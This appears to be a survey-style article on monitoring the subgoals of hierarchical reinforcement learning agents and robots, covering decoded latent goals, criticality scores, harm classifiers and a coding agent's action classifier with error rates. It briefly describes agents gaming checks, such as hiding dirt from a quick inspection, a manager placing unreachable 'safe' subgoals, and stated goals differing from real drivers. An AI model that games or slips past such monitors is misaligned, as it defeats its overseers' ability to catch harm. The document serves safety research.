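# Monitoring the High-Level Goals of Deployed Reinforcement Learning Agents

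## Hierarchical agents, subgoals and monitors

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by rewarding it for the results of its actions. Some of these agents, called hierarchical agents, work on two levels. An upper level, the manager, picks an intermediate target, or subgoal, such as "pick up the plate", and a lower level, the worker, chooses the movements or commands meant to reach it. Goal monitoring is the proposal that a separate program should read the subgoals while the agent is in use, judge whether pursuing them could cause harm, and raise an alarm or step in when one looks dangerous. This is appealing because an agent may issue thousands of actions for each subgoal, while a person can often understand the subgoal at a glance. How much a monitor can learn from the subgoal depends on how the two levels work together.

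### From single actions to options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes the standard form of reinforcement learning, in which time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent perceives the state of its environment and chooses an action. One step later the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. Training looks for a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

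Each decision in this scheme lasts only one step, which makes long tasks difficult. A robot that earns its reward only when the kitchen is clean has to find, by chance, a sequence of thousands of joint movements that cleans it (the exploration problem) and then work out which of those movements mattered (the credit assignment problem). Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) argue in their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* that hierarchy eases both problems. The agent can try out whole behaviours instead of single movements, trace a failure to one of a few segments, and reuse a behaviour in the next task. But a hierarchy that fits the task badly slows learning or rules out the best solution. For example, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors may struggle with a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

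The usual formal unit for such a behaviour is the option, which Sutton and colleagues define by three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives for every state the probability that the option stops there.

In their example, an option for opening a door can start wherever a door is present. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, where the option ends with the probability given by its termination condition and otherwise continues. When it ends, a higher-level policy picks the next option. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step.

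Two features of this definition matter for monitoring. First, an option can be interrupted before it finishes. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better than its original plan by interrupting an option when another has become more valuable, and a safety monitor needs the same mechanism to stop an agent midway. Second, an option need not have a subgoal, because the definition requires only a way of acting and a rule for stopping. This makes monitoring harder. Many later methods give each option an objective, often with its own internal reward, but they differ in how they represent the option to the rest of the system. Klissarov and colleagues list an index number, a continuous vector, a target state, a piece of code and a sentence. They also count as hierarchical some agents that consist of a single network with the options encoded in its parameters. A monitor can read a sentence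 directly, but it has to decode a vector, known as a latent goal, and the single network provides no separate signal to decode.

### Managers and workers

The manager-worker scheme is older than options. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) described a hierarchy in which each manager sets the tasks and rewards for the level below, and only the lowest level acts on the world. They tested it on a 32-by-32 maze, repeatedly divided into quarters. A manager in charge of one region could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search within the current region. The feudal system was slower than ordinary one-level learning at first, because it wasted many moves on commands it could not yet carry out. Later it learned to find the goal much faster, and a similar pattern appeared when they moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the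 advantage is weak evidence of how much the hierarchy helps.

The hierarchy relied on two rules. Under "reward hiding", a worker receives reward only for reaching its assigned subgoal, whether or not that helps with the manager's own task. Under "information hiding", a manager receives only as much detail about the world as its own choices require, and no information about how the level below carried out an order.

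Reward hiding makes subgoals more useful for monitoring because it pushes the worker to do what the subgoal specifies, so the subgoal should predict the behaviour. It also means that a competent worker will carry out a mistaken or harmful order as readily as a sensible one, which is a reason to check the orders. Information hiding limits what a subgoal reveals, because a subgoal at the manager's level of detail leaves out how the worker will reach it. In the maze, the topmost manager had only one command available, "search here", so reading that level alone would not have shown where the agent was heading. Dayan and Hinton also point out that workers need not understand their orders at first. After training, a command means to a worker whatever the worker does on receiving it, and a label such as "north" is the experimenter's description of that behaviour.

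### One chore at two levels

A household robot gives a concrete sense of the difference in scale. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, built a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms in homes absent from its training data. On a command such as "place the dishes in the sink", the model first predicts a short text label for the next step and then produces motor targets to carry it out. Those targets are 18 or 19 numbers, covering the arm joints, the grippers, the height of the torso and the speed of the base, and the model sends a fresh set 50 times a second. Many of the test chores took two to five minutes, which comes to between 6,000 and 15,000 commands. A three-minute run is 9,000 commands, or more than 160,000 separate numbers. As subgoals, the same three minutes might read:

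1. go to the counter
2. pick up the plate
3. put the plate in the sink
4. pick up the cup
5. put the cup in the sink

Each line stands for about 1,800 motor commands. A person can read the list in a few seconds but couldn't tell from the commands what the robot was doing.

The model's structure makes the list look more informative still. Black and colleagues split its output into two factors:

P(commands, subgoal | scene, task) = P(commands | scene, subgoal) × P(subgoal | scene, task)

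The factor that produces the commands does not include the task, so "place the dishes in the sink" can affect the arms only through the subgoal, which is an English phrase. The commands also depend on the scene and on everything the network learned about how to move, so the subgoal narrows down the movements without fully determining them. The robot also has no separate collision detection. The subgoal "pick up the plate" is the same whether the arm avoids the glass next to the plate or knocks it onto the floor.

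In this robot, one network acts as both manager and worker, so the two roles need not be separate programs. Like similar robots, π0.5 has the two-level structure of hierarchical reinforcement learning, but it is not a clear example of a reinforcement learning agent because it learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards.

### The 2016 suggestion

The idea that this structure might help people monitor agents goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists research problems about accidents in machine learning, including "scalable oversight". A designer may care most about how happy a user would be with a cleaning robot's work after inspecting it for a few hours, but that inspection takes too long to repeat for every training example. Rewarding the robot based on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, gives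 it an incentive to hide the dirt.

Amodei and colleagues discussed hierarchical reinforcement learning as one possible remedy and called it particularly promising. The top-level agent takes relatively few, highly abstract actions, each lasting a long time, and its rewards can be just as infrequent. It delegates each action to sub-agents and gives them an artificial reward for completing it, so they get plenty of feedback even when people provide very little.

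However, they warned in a footnote that sub-agents may take actions that do not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent's actions may not serve the human's. A person who has made sure that the top-level agent's goals are good therefore still has to check whether the sub-agents are pursuing them.

The 2016 proposal aimed to save human effort in training. Reading a finished agent's subgoals goes further, and Klissarov and colleagues come close to suggesting it when they discuss interpretability. They observe that the forces at a robot's joints are hard to interpret, whereas people can follow "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor", and can correct the robot at that level. They add that not every hierarchical method produces interpretable behaviour. They describe what hierarchy could offer, but they report no test of whether people or programs catch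 more harm by reading subgoals.

### Which deployed systems have subgoals to read

For a long time the question was mostly academic, since hierarchical agents lived in mazes and simulators. Two kinds of system have changed that.

The first kind is the robot with a planner. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to π0.5 in which a high-level policy issues subtasks in words and a second model generates pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. The pictures supply detail that the words leave out, such as how to grasp the handle when the subtask is "open the fridge door". A person can also take over from the planner and talk the robot through a new chore step by step, so people can already intervene through the channel that a monitor would read. Some of the training data comes from robots that had undergone reinforcement learning. The model is in commercial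 use in a robot for restaurants, warehouses and hotels, according to the company's announcement, *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026). That robot may not always produce subgoals for a monitor to read, though, because π0.7 can also work from an instruction without subtasks or pictures.

Subgoals can take very different forms in research robots. In *Pixel* (2026), a vision-language model turns a request into a sequence of skills from a fixed library, and each skill maps to an instruction that the planner is not allowed to rewrite. Somebody could vet every skill in such a library before deployment, so that a monitor would only need to check the order in which the robot uses the skills and the circumstances in which it uses them. *Pixel* includes a monitor that judges from camera images whether the robot has finished or is stuck, but it does not check for harm. The planner in *PAIR* (2026), a household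 system, is less constrained. At each query it can issue a new physical subtask, continue the current one, wait, end the episode or call a smart-home device directly. Device calls bypass the worker, so a monitor that read only the physical subtasks would miss them.

The other kind is the language-model agent, which uses a language model to act through tools such as a command line or a web browser. These agents are now usually trained in part by reinforcement learning, and many write a plan, an ordered list of subgoals, before they start. Some also delegate subtasks to other agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes an orchestrator that creates subagents during the run and gives each one a role, a model, a set of tools and a prompt describing its subtask. The orchestrator thus acts as a manager that sets subgoals in plain language.

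Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reports that its Kimi K2.5 can delegate to up to 100 subagents across up to 1,500 coordinated steps, and that K2.6 can delegate to up to 300 subagents across up to 4,000 steps. K2.5 is the closest match to the textbook picture because Moonshot trained the orchestrator itself by reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no public disclosure of such training by the developer of any other industrial system it covered. Other companies' products may also have an orchestrator that directs subagents, but outsiders cannot tell how those orchestrators learned to delegate.

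### Three jobs for a monitor

A monitor can do three jobs, and doing one well is weak evidence that it can do the others. It can review the record of a run afterwards. Review can be slow and thorough, and it can lead to a better agent next time, but any harm in that run has already happened. It can raise an alarm while the agent carries on, which helps only if a person or another program reacts in time. Or it can block a step until the check is complete. Blocking prevents harm directly, but every false alarm interrupts legitimate work, and every check adds delay.

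Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has all three. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that examines each tool call before it runs and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. A separate check scans web pages, files and tool outputs for planted instructions and raises an alarm to the agent itself by adding a warning to the model's context. For review, Anthropic took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade them for severity of harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto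 mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of that gap may come from differences between the users and their tasks.

The same document gives a good reason for automating the job. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

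Those figures concern single actions. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people pay more attention at the level of goals, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how much harm they catch, because users may also reject a plan for being clumsy or missing the point.

There are three competing views on what an automated monitor should look at. The first is that it should read the agent's subgoals or whole plans and flag those whose pursuit could cause harm. Some must be decoded first, such as the learned subgoals of an agent called Director. The second is that it should block or replace individual actions before they take effect, whatever the goal behind them. The strictest form of this check, called a shield, is derived from a formal model and a written safety rule. The third is that it should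 compare the agent's stated goals with its behaviour and the activity inside its network, because the goal an agent states may not be the one that drives what it does.

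## The case for watching goals: decoding learned subgoals

Latent goals are the hardest subgoals to monitor because they exist only as numbers inside a network. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) proposed monitoring such goals in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*. Their agent, Director, learns from camera images or game screens and sets its subgoals as lists of numbers, which one of its networks can turn into pictures. They concede in the impact statement that Director does not directly address safety. But they suggest that people could use the pictures to audit failures afterwards, and that in some situations a "human or automated observer" monitoring the goals could make it possible to intervene.

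Hafner and colleagues did not build such a monitor, although *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) had proposed vetting an agent's subgoals earlier that year. Nobody seems to have published a monitor for Director's goals since, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) still cites Director as its example of planning over latent goals. Several later systems contain parts of such a monitor, and Director's design is public, so we can work out how a monitor would fit and where it would have trouble.

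### How Director arrives at a goal

Director has four parts, which learn at the same time. The first, the world model, compresses what the agent has seen and done so far into a state of 1,024 numbers. The world model has four networks. One updates the state when a new image arrives. Another predicts the next state from the current state and an action, without using the new image. A third predicts the reward, and the fourth, the image decoder, rebuilds the image from the state. Training penalizes differences between the rebuilt image and the real one, so the state has to keep much of what the image shows.

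The manager could in principle choose any 1,024 numbers as a goal, but that space is very large to search. The second part, the goal autoencoder, therefore learns to compress each state into a short code and expand it back into an approximate copy of the state. Each code has eight positions with eight possible values each, giving 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) possible goals.

The manager picks a new code every eight steps. It learns to maximize future task reward plus a bonus, weighted a tenth as much, for reaching states that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. Poor reconstruction suggests that the agent has rarely visited a state. The bonus therefore draws the agent towards unfamiliar states, where a decoder or harm classifier trained on the agent's past experience is likely to be least reliable.

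The worker receives the expanded code, a full state of 1,024 numbers, and chooses an action at every step. As in Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, its reward depends only on how closely the agent's state matches the goal. Hafner (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, explains that the worker therefore has no knowledge of the task. The goals must direct almost everything the agent does for the task. Hafner and colleagues also tested a version whose worker receives some task reward as well. It matched the performance of Dreamer, a similar agent without a hierarchy, but a monitor would learn less from its goals because the task reward also steers the worker.

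While the agent runs, the parts work in a fixed order (the sign ~ means a random draw from a network's probabilities):

1. The world model updates the state, s.
2. On every eighth step, the manager picks a code: z ~ mgr(z | s).
3. The goal decoder expands the code into a goal state: g = dec(z).
4. The worker picks an action: a ~ wkr(a | s, g).
5. The environment carries out the action and returns a new image.

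To see a goal, a person feeds g to the image decoder. The agent never uses the resulting picture, but the decoder makes it from the same 1,024 numbers that the worker receives. *Hieros* (Mattes, Schlosser and Herbrich, 2023) extended the design to more than two levels, with goals that people can decode at each level. Its workers did better when they received the short code instead of the expanded state. With the short code, the picture no longer shows the worker's input, but it should remain a fair guide because the reward still measures similarity to the expanded state.

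The short codes also seem to keep goals interpretable. In a variant of Director without the autoencoder, where the manager set all 1,024 numbers directly, the decoded goals were uninterpretable and the agent failed in many environments. A plausible explanation is that the goal decoder learned to produce states like those the agent has visited, whereas an unrestricted manager can choose numbers that correspond to no scene.

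### What the decoded goals showed

In the ant maze task, a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze using a camera on its body. The agent controls the torque at each joint and earns reward only while the robot touches a target object. In the medium-sized maze, the decoded goals first showed the purple wall in the middle. Once the robot had reached that wall, they showed the target, and then the brown wall behind it, which led the robot onto the target. As training went on, the worker became able to reach more distant goals and the manager set fewer intermediate ones, so a better-trained agent may give a monitor less detail.

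The maze makes the method look a little better than it is. Hafner and colleagues gave the walls different colours so that the robot could tell where it was, and a viewer can use the same colours to tell where it is heading. A picture of a wall would reveal much less in a building with white corridors.

In one maze from DMLab, a collection of first-person 3D environments, collecting the reward object triggers an animation as the agent teleports to a random place, and the decoded goals showed this animation. In the video game Pong, they showed a higher score. Someone looking at these images can see the result the manager has set but not how the worker will achieve it, and a higher score looks the same whether the agent gets it by playing fairly or by exploiting a bug.

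In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the agent's goals looked more like the steps of a plan. The first goals showed wood, a pickaxe and a sword in the inventory at the bottom of the screen. Later goals showed a cave where the agent could find stone. As night fell, they showed a small cave or island where it could hide from monsters. Goals like these could be very useful for monitoring.

But the inventory usually mattered more than the terrain around the agent. Each goal in Director is a complete state, with nothing to mark which parts matter. Hafner and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest masks that would let the manager specify only the relevant parts. The worker can also learn to ignore parts of the goal image. In another DMLab task, it reached the right balloons whatever wall textures the goal showed. If a decoded goal shows a person lying on the floor in the background,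 a monitor has no direct way to tell whether that is part of what the agent is aiming for.

The goals for Walker, a simulated two-legged figure, showed the body leaning forward with both feet off the ground and the floor pattern shifted. The worker filled in the leg movements. Hafner and colleagues point out that such an image cannot show the whole goal. The underlying numbers describe a full state, which can include velocity, so the manager was probably also setting a high forward speed. This matters for safety because a robot arm can produce the same still image whether it reaches a person's hand gently or at full speed.

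All these pictures come from example episodes. Hafner and colleagues judged the goals meaningful, but they did not measure how well a viewer could predict the agent's behaviour from them or test whether anyone could pick out a harmful goal.

### Where a monitor would connect

A monitor fits naturally between steps 3 and 4, when the goal exists but the worker has not yet acted on it. At that point, the monitor could read the code, the goal state or the decoded picture.

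The code is useful for monitoring because it has a finite number of possible values, so someone could check every goal before deployment. At one picture a second, a person would need about 194 days without a break, while a program that checked a thousand a second would finish in under five hours. The results would hold only while the networks stayed frozen, since further training changes what each code means. A bigger problem is that the danger often depends on where the agent starts. For example, a goal on the far side of a busy road is harmless if the robot is already there.

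The monitor therefore has to score the goal together with the current state. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a scorer that estimates the probability that a proposed subgoal is safe given the current state. They tested it in a version of the ant maze where every step too close to a wall counted as a violation. Checking safety only at the manager's level reduced violations substantially. The robot could still break the rule on its way to a safe subgoal, so adding a check on the worker reduced violations further and made the results more consistent.

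They also encountered a problem that a deployed monitor would face. When the scorer evaluated only the destination, the manager could learn to place subgoals in safe spots that the worker could not easily reach, such as behind an obstacle. They fixed this by also estimating the total future cost of choosing each subgoal. A monitor for Director would probably need a similar estimate to judge the pursuit of a goal as well as its end point.

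Gorbov and colleagues used their scorer to train the manager, not to monitor a finished agent. During training, a manager can learn to avoid goals that score badly, but a monitor has to catch the bad goals that remain. Their task was also easier in one respect, because they designed the goal space by hand for each environment. Director learns its goals, so a monitor has to extract the relevant facts from the goal state or from the picture.

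### Scoring the goal state

Scoring the 1,024 numbers directly would avoid the image decoder and might capture the velocity missing from the Walker pictures. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a classifier that works on similar states, dividing those of a world model into failures and non-failures. Researchers can train it after the world model is finished, so a monitor of this type would not require changes to the agent.

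The same method uses the world model to estimate which states leave the robot unable to avoid failure. This would be useful for monitoring goals, because such a state can look harmless, as when a robot is a metre from a wall but moving too fast to stop. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change the rules during use by supplying an image of a forbidden situation, and the safety filter adapts to it. An operator could use this to rule out a new kind of goal without retraining the monitor.

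However, a state learned from camera images can leave out the fact that makes a situation dangerous. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the example of temperature, which ordinary colour images barely show. It also describes spills that a model recognizes once they happen but cannot predict, because the images do not show whether the bottle is full. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a safe and an unsafe situation can share the same state. A filter must then classify both the same way, whatever its threshold.

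The world model's predictions also become unreliable in situations it has not learned about. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows a case in which the model predicts that a robot will enter a failure region and then teleport to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will underestimate the risk of failure. Director's exploration bonus makes the problem worse because it pushes the manager towards unfamiliar states.

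### Scoring the picture

The other option is to show the decoded picture to a vision-language model, which already has general knowledge about knives, stairs and hot stoves that a small classifier would have to learn from labelled examples. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) does something similar for a robot arm in a toy kitchen. A vision-language model is given the predicted outcomes of several action plans, rejects plans that raise safety concerns such as collisions, and picks the one that best fits the user's request. *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025) takes an intermediate route, fine-tuning a vision-language model to judge outcomes from the world model's states without first turning them into images.

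A monitor that relies on decoded pictures is limited by their accuracy. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), objects irrelevant to the task almost disappeared from the imagined frames in one environment, and in another they were missing or in the wrong place. Such errors may not hurt the robot's performance, but they could hide a child or a pet from the monitor while the robot fetches a cup. A convincing picture is also not strong evidence that the plan is sound. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the agent's predicted subgoals decoded into plausible scenes even though the agent had serious control failures.

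Director has an advantage here over some newer planners because its image decoder is part of the world model and helped shape the states during training. *H-JEPA* (2026) fits a decoder to the finished model purely for visualization. Such decoders vary in quality. *LePlanner* (2026) reports one that reproduces its simple two-room environment almost perfectly. Another, for a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, can locate the block but is too imprecise for blur to count as evidence about the underlying model. A monitor for these agents would need its own decoder and a separate test of how faithfully that decoder renders hazards.

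### Filters that already run

Robots already use filters at the point where a goal monitor would sit. *GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna et al., 2024) adds one to systems in which an image or video generator proposes pictures of the next subgoal and a low-level policy tries to reach them. A classifier uses the current scene and the instruction to estimate the probability that each proposed subgoal would make progress, and the low-level policy receives only the best candidate. Together with a change to the training images, this filtering improved success rates by an average of 25% relative to the original systems.

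The filter detects progress, not harm. One difference between the two tasks is the training data. Hatch and colleagues could easily produce bad examples by pairing a scene with the wrong instruction or goal image, or by reversing the order of two images. Examples of harmful goals would be harder to produce, because somebody would have to collect or simulate dangerous scenes. Generated pictures also differ from camera images in colour, sharpness and the shapes of objects, which can cause a classifier to make mistakes. Hatch and colleagues made theirs more robust by applying different random crops and colour shifts to the two images in each pair, and this technique would carry over to a filter for harm.

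*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a working harm monitor of this type, although it evaluates proposed actions, not subgoals. The robot's policy proposes a batch of 16 commands, and its own video model predicts the resulting scene. A small separate network, Safe-Guard, then scores the risk using the commands, the robot's state, the current camera views and the predicted scene. If the risk is too high, the robot retreats instead of acting. Shan and colleagues trained Safe-Guard on about 25,000 short windows, each labelled by what happened when the commands ran, such as a collision, a dropped object or a knife touching a hand.

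In simulated trials on the training tasks, Safe-Guard cut the share of runs with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8% without reducing task success. On tasks it was not trained on, the share fell from 29.8% to 17.3%. A monitor that uses predicted outcomes can therefore prevent a good deal of harm, but it is less effective on unfamiliar tasks, where people would most want protection.

Adding the imagined scene raised Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe cases accepted, by 4.8 percentage points. The gain was 7.9 points for drops and falls, which often show only in the outcome. Safe-Guard depended much more on the commands, however. When Shan and colleagues swapped in the commands from a different case, balanced accuracy fell by 36.8 points, compared with 10.9 when they swapped the imagined scene. This is discouraging for a monitor that sees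 only goals, but Safe-Guard deals with hazards about a second ahead, such as slips and knocks, which depend on the exact movement. The commands would be less help in detecting a goal that sends a robot into the wrong room.

On a benchmark of 300 questions, Safe-Guard scored 94.2%, while the best of ten leading general-purpose models scored 73.0% without special training. The general-purpose models were given the current views and the commands but no imagined scene, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would judge a decoded goal. Shan and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters and supplied it with imagined frames. It scored 91.1%, so specialized training seems to be worth the effort.

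### 375 goals a minute

An episode in the ant maze lasts 3,000 steps, and the manager sets a new goal every eight steps, for a total of 375. The robot acts 50 times a second, so the episode takes one minute and each goal lasts 0.16 seconds. An observer would have to judge more than six pictures a second, which no person can do. A person could review the episode afterwards or look at a sample, but live monitoring has to be automatic, and even a low false alarm rate adds up over 375 checks.

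If the worker waits for approval, the monitor has to answer within a single step, 20 milliseconds, to avoid slowing the robot down. If the worker starts on the new goal during the check, the monitor has up to 160 milliseconds before the next goal arrives, but by then the worker may have taken all eight actions. As a compromise, the worker could keep following the last approved goal until the new one passes. At Safe-Guard's speed of 32 milliseconds per check, the worker would follow the old goal for two extra steps and the new one for the remaining six. That figure comes from different models and a different robot, so it shows only that such a check is feasible.

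The system also needs a way to respond when the monitor rejects a goal. Director's manager produces probabilities over codes, so it could draw another code, much as Hatch and colleagues choose among several candidates. If the manager keeps producing bad goals, the robot needs a fallback. In simulation, Safe-Guard moves the robot arm back towards an earlier position and stops it after three rejections in a row. That is sensible for an arm on a table, but a walking robot may fall over if it stops mid-stride.

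Many of the 375 checks would be nearly identical. The pictures Hafner and colleagues published for the medium-sized maze show about three distinct targets. The monitor could reuse its verdict while the goal and surroundings stayed much the same, and spend more time on new goals.

### Why goals instead of actions

Director sets one goal for only every eight actions, while the household robot π0.5 issues 1,800 motor commands for each subgoal. But the number of distinct decisions is a better measure of the advantage of monitoring goals than these ratios. Over 3,000 steps, each with its own set of joint torques, the robot Director controls makes only a few choices about where to go. A monitor that examines those choices has time to check each one more carefully than a monitor that has to approve every movement.

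Monitoring goals also gives earlier warning. Director's manager often learns to choose the most distant goals that the worker can reach, so a goal may describe a place several seconds away, even though the manager replaces the goal every 0.16 seconds. If that place is dangerous, the monitor can flag it while the robot is still far away, and can check again with each new goal. A check on individual actions may not detect a problem until the robot is close to the danger, because each step on the way there is ordinary.

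Finally, goals are easier for a person or program to interpret than individual actions. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that monitoring an agent that operates a computer is harder than monitoring ordinary harmful requests, probably because a single click or keystroke lacks the context that would reveal the harm. Monitors did better when they first summarized the individual interactions and then judged the overall pattern. Those summaries came from the agent's behaviour, so the result supports judging at a higher level but doesn't show that an agent's own goals are a reliable guide. However, a monitor that relies on behaviour has to wait until there is enough of it to judge. In the ant maze, nobody could tell from the first few joint torques which wall the robot was walking towards, but the decoded goal showed a purple wall before the robot had taken a step.

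## The case for watching goals: screening subgoals written in words

A monitor doesn't have to decode subgoals written as sentences, as it does with Director's goals, but it still has to judge whether they describe something dangerous. Spielberg and Azaria proposed a scheme for this in *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* (2021), and it also appeared in *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022). Their agent asks a person for permission only for subgoals that could do serious harm. In 2026, two research groups built monitors that make a similar judgement for household robots. EMBGuard checks one subtask at a time, and PlanGuard checks a whole plan.

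### Asking only about critical subgoals

In the 2021 scheme, a person gives the agent a task and the agent comes up with one subgoal at a time. If told to fetch a cup of tea, it might decide to fill the kettle and, once that is done, decide to switch it on. A person could approve every subgoal, but Spielberg and Azaria point out that a robot that asked for permission every 30 seconds while cooking dinner would save its owner little or no effort.

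A separate program, the criticality model, therefore first scores each subgoal from 0 to 1 for potential harm. "Put the pillow on the bed!" should score near 0 and "Smash the laptop with the hammer!" near 1. The agent pursues subgoals that score below a threshold and asks about the rest.

Missing a harmful subgoal is more serious than flagging a harmless one, which only leads to an unnecessary question. The criticality model should therefore give every harmful subgoal a high score, even if some harmless ones get high scores too. For example, an agent working for an intelligence officer might propose to "Send the secret military report to B.M.!" That is probably fine if B.M. is a colleague and disastrous if B.M. works for the enemy. The model can give the subgoal a high score without identifying B.M., and the officer can then decide whether to allow it.

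Similarly, a simple model may give a high score both to adding detergent to a salad, which is dangerous, and to adding it to the laundry, which is not, because both mention detergent. Spielberg and Azaria accept this. They argue that a monitor that had to distinguish dangerous uses from harmless ones in every case would need nearly as much understanding of human values as a perfectly safe agent, which would only move the original problem into the monitor.

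### Verbs, objects and valued things

Spielberg and Azaria suggest three reasons why a subgoal might be critical:

- Verb-based criticality comes from a destructive verb applied to something valuable. Smashing a laptop scores high, while smashing a banana may score low.
- Object-based criticality comes from a dangerous object, such as detergent, whatever the agent does with it.
- Value-based criticality comes from a person or thing on a list of special cases that the owner has drawn up. "Put the baby on the balcony!" contains no dangerous word but could be deadly in freezing weather.

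The model would split the command into its verb, direct object and indirect object, score each reason, and combine the scores by taking either the maximum or a weighted sum. The maximum looks safer. Suppose putting detergent in a salad scores 1 for its object and 0 for the other two reasons. With equal weights of one third, the weighted sum is only 0.33, so a robot with a threshold of 0.7 would add the detergent without asking.

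The owner can also correct the model. In an imagined conversation, a robot has put a cat in the fridge without asking, because the subgoal scored 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7. The owner adds the cat to the list of valued things, and the score rises to 1. This fix is imprecise, since the robot will now also ask before feeding the cat.

### Setting the threshold

Spielberg and Azaria propose choosing the threshold from data:

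1. Collect actions spread evenly over the range of criticality.
2. Ask several people whether they would want the agent to request permission for each action, and take the majority answer.
3. Score every action with the criticality model.
4. Choose a confidence level, such as 95%.
5. Set the threshold as high as possible while keeping 95% of the "permission required" actions above it.

Suppose people want to be asked about 80 of 200 actions. At least 76 of those 80 must score above the threshold. If the fifth-lowest score among the 80 is 0.46, the threshold goes just below 0.46, and the agent carries out the four lowest-scoring actions of the 80 without asking. It also asks about any of the other 120 actions that score above the threshold. The procedure controls the share of misses but not the false alarm rate, which depends on how well the model separates the two groups. With a poor model,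 the threshold has to drop until the agent asks about nearly everything.

The 95% figure also applies only to the actions in the sample. Spielberg and Azaria allow the same actions to be used both to train the model and to set the threshold. Models usually do better on their training data than on new cases, so more than 5% would probably be missed in use. Setting the threshold on a fresh set of actions would make it more reliable. The labels also record only what people want to be asked about. Someone who doesn't know that two cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed would see no reason for the robot to ask.

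Spielberg and Azaria say that they present no criticality model and leave that to a later paper. Their case for the scheme is therefore an argument about what would be feasible, without evidence of how many questions a robot would ask at a 95% threshold.

### Is potential harm easier to judge?

The scheme depends on potential harm being much easier to judge than actual harm. Software agents provide some support for this. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a language model reviews proposed actions, and a person must approve any that are irreversible or potentially harmful. For example, typing sensitive information into a website needs approval, but clicking a button that only changes the focus does not. The model is supposed to ask for approval when it is unsure. This is close to the criticality scheme, except that the model gives a yes or no instead of a score.

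Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a similar check, the classifier in Claude Code. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. It missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding a slower stage, which reasons about whatever the filter flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

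This supports Spielberg and Azaria's claim, though 52 cases is a small sample. Recognizing that deleting files could do damage was easier than deciding whether this deletion was acceptable. But a software command often contains most of what makes it dangerous, while a physical command may be dangerous only because of its surroundings.

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, show how much this matters with commands to factory machines. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" may be safe when the beam of a protective light sensor is clear, and unsafe when something blocks it. A monitor that reads only the text receives the same input both times. If it always gives the same answer, it is wrong in one of the two cases. Guessing does not help. If it answers "allow" with probability q, it is right about the safe case with probability q and about the unsafe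 case with probability 1 − q, so the expected number of correct answers is

q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2.

They tested four language models on 15 such pairs. In the main test, no model got more than one pair right from the text alone, and adding the safety rules did not help. The models also needed the machine's current state, but some could not use it. When they received it along with the text, they got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right.

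The proof does not rule out a criticality model, because potential harm is a different quantity. Let h(c, s) be the harm that command c would do in state s. One way to define potential harm is as the worst case over all states:

H(c) = maxₛ h(c, s)

H depends only on the command, so a monitor could in principle compute it from the text. But many ordinary commands are dangerous in some state. Under this definition, the speed command is critical even when the sensor is clear, and putting the baby on the balcony is critical even on a warm afternoon. To keep the number of questions down, the monitor has to account for how likely the dangerous states are, which requires information about the surroundings.

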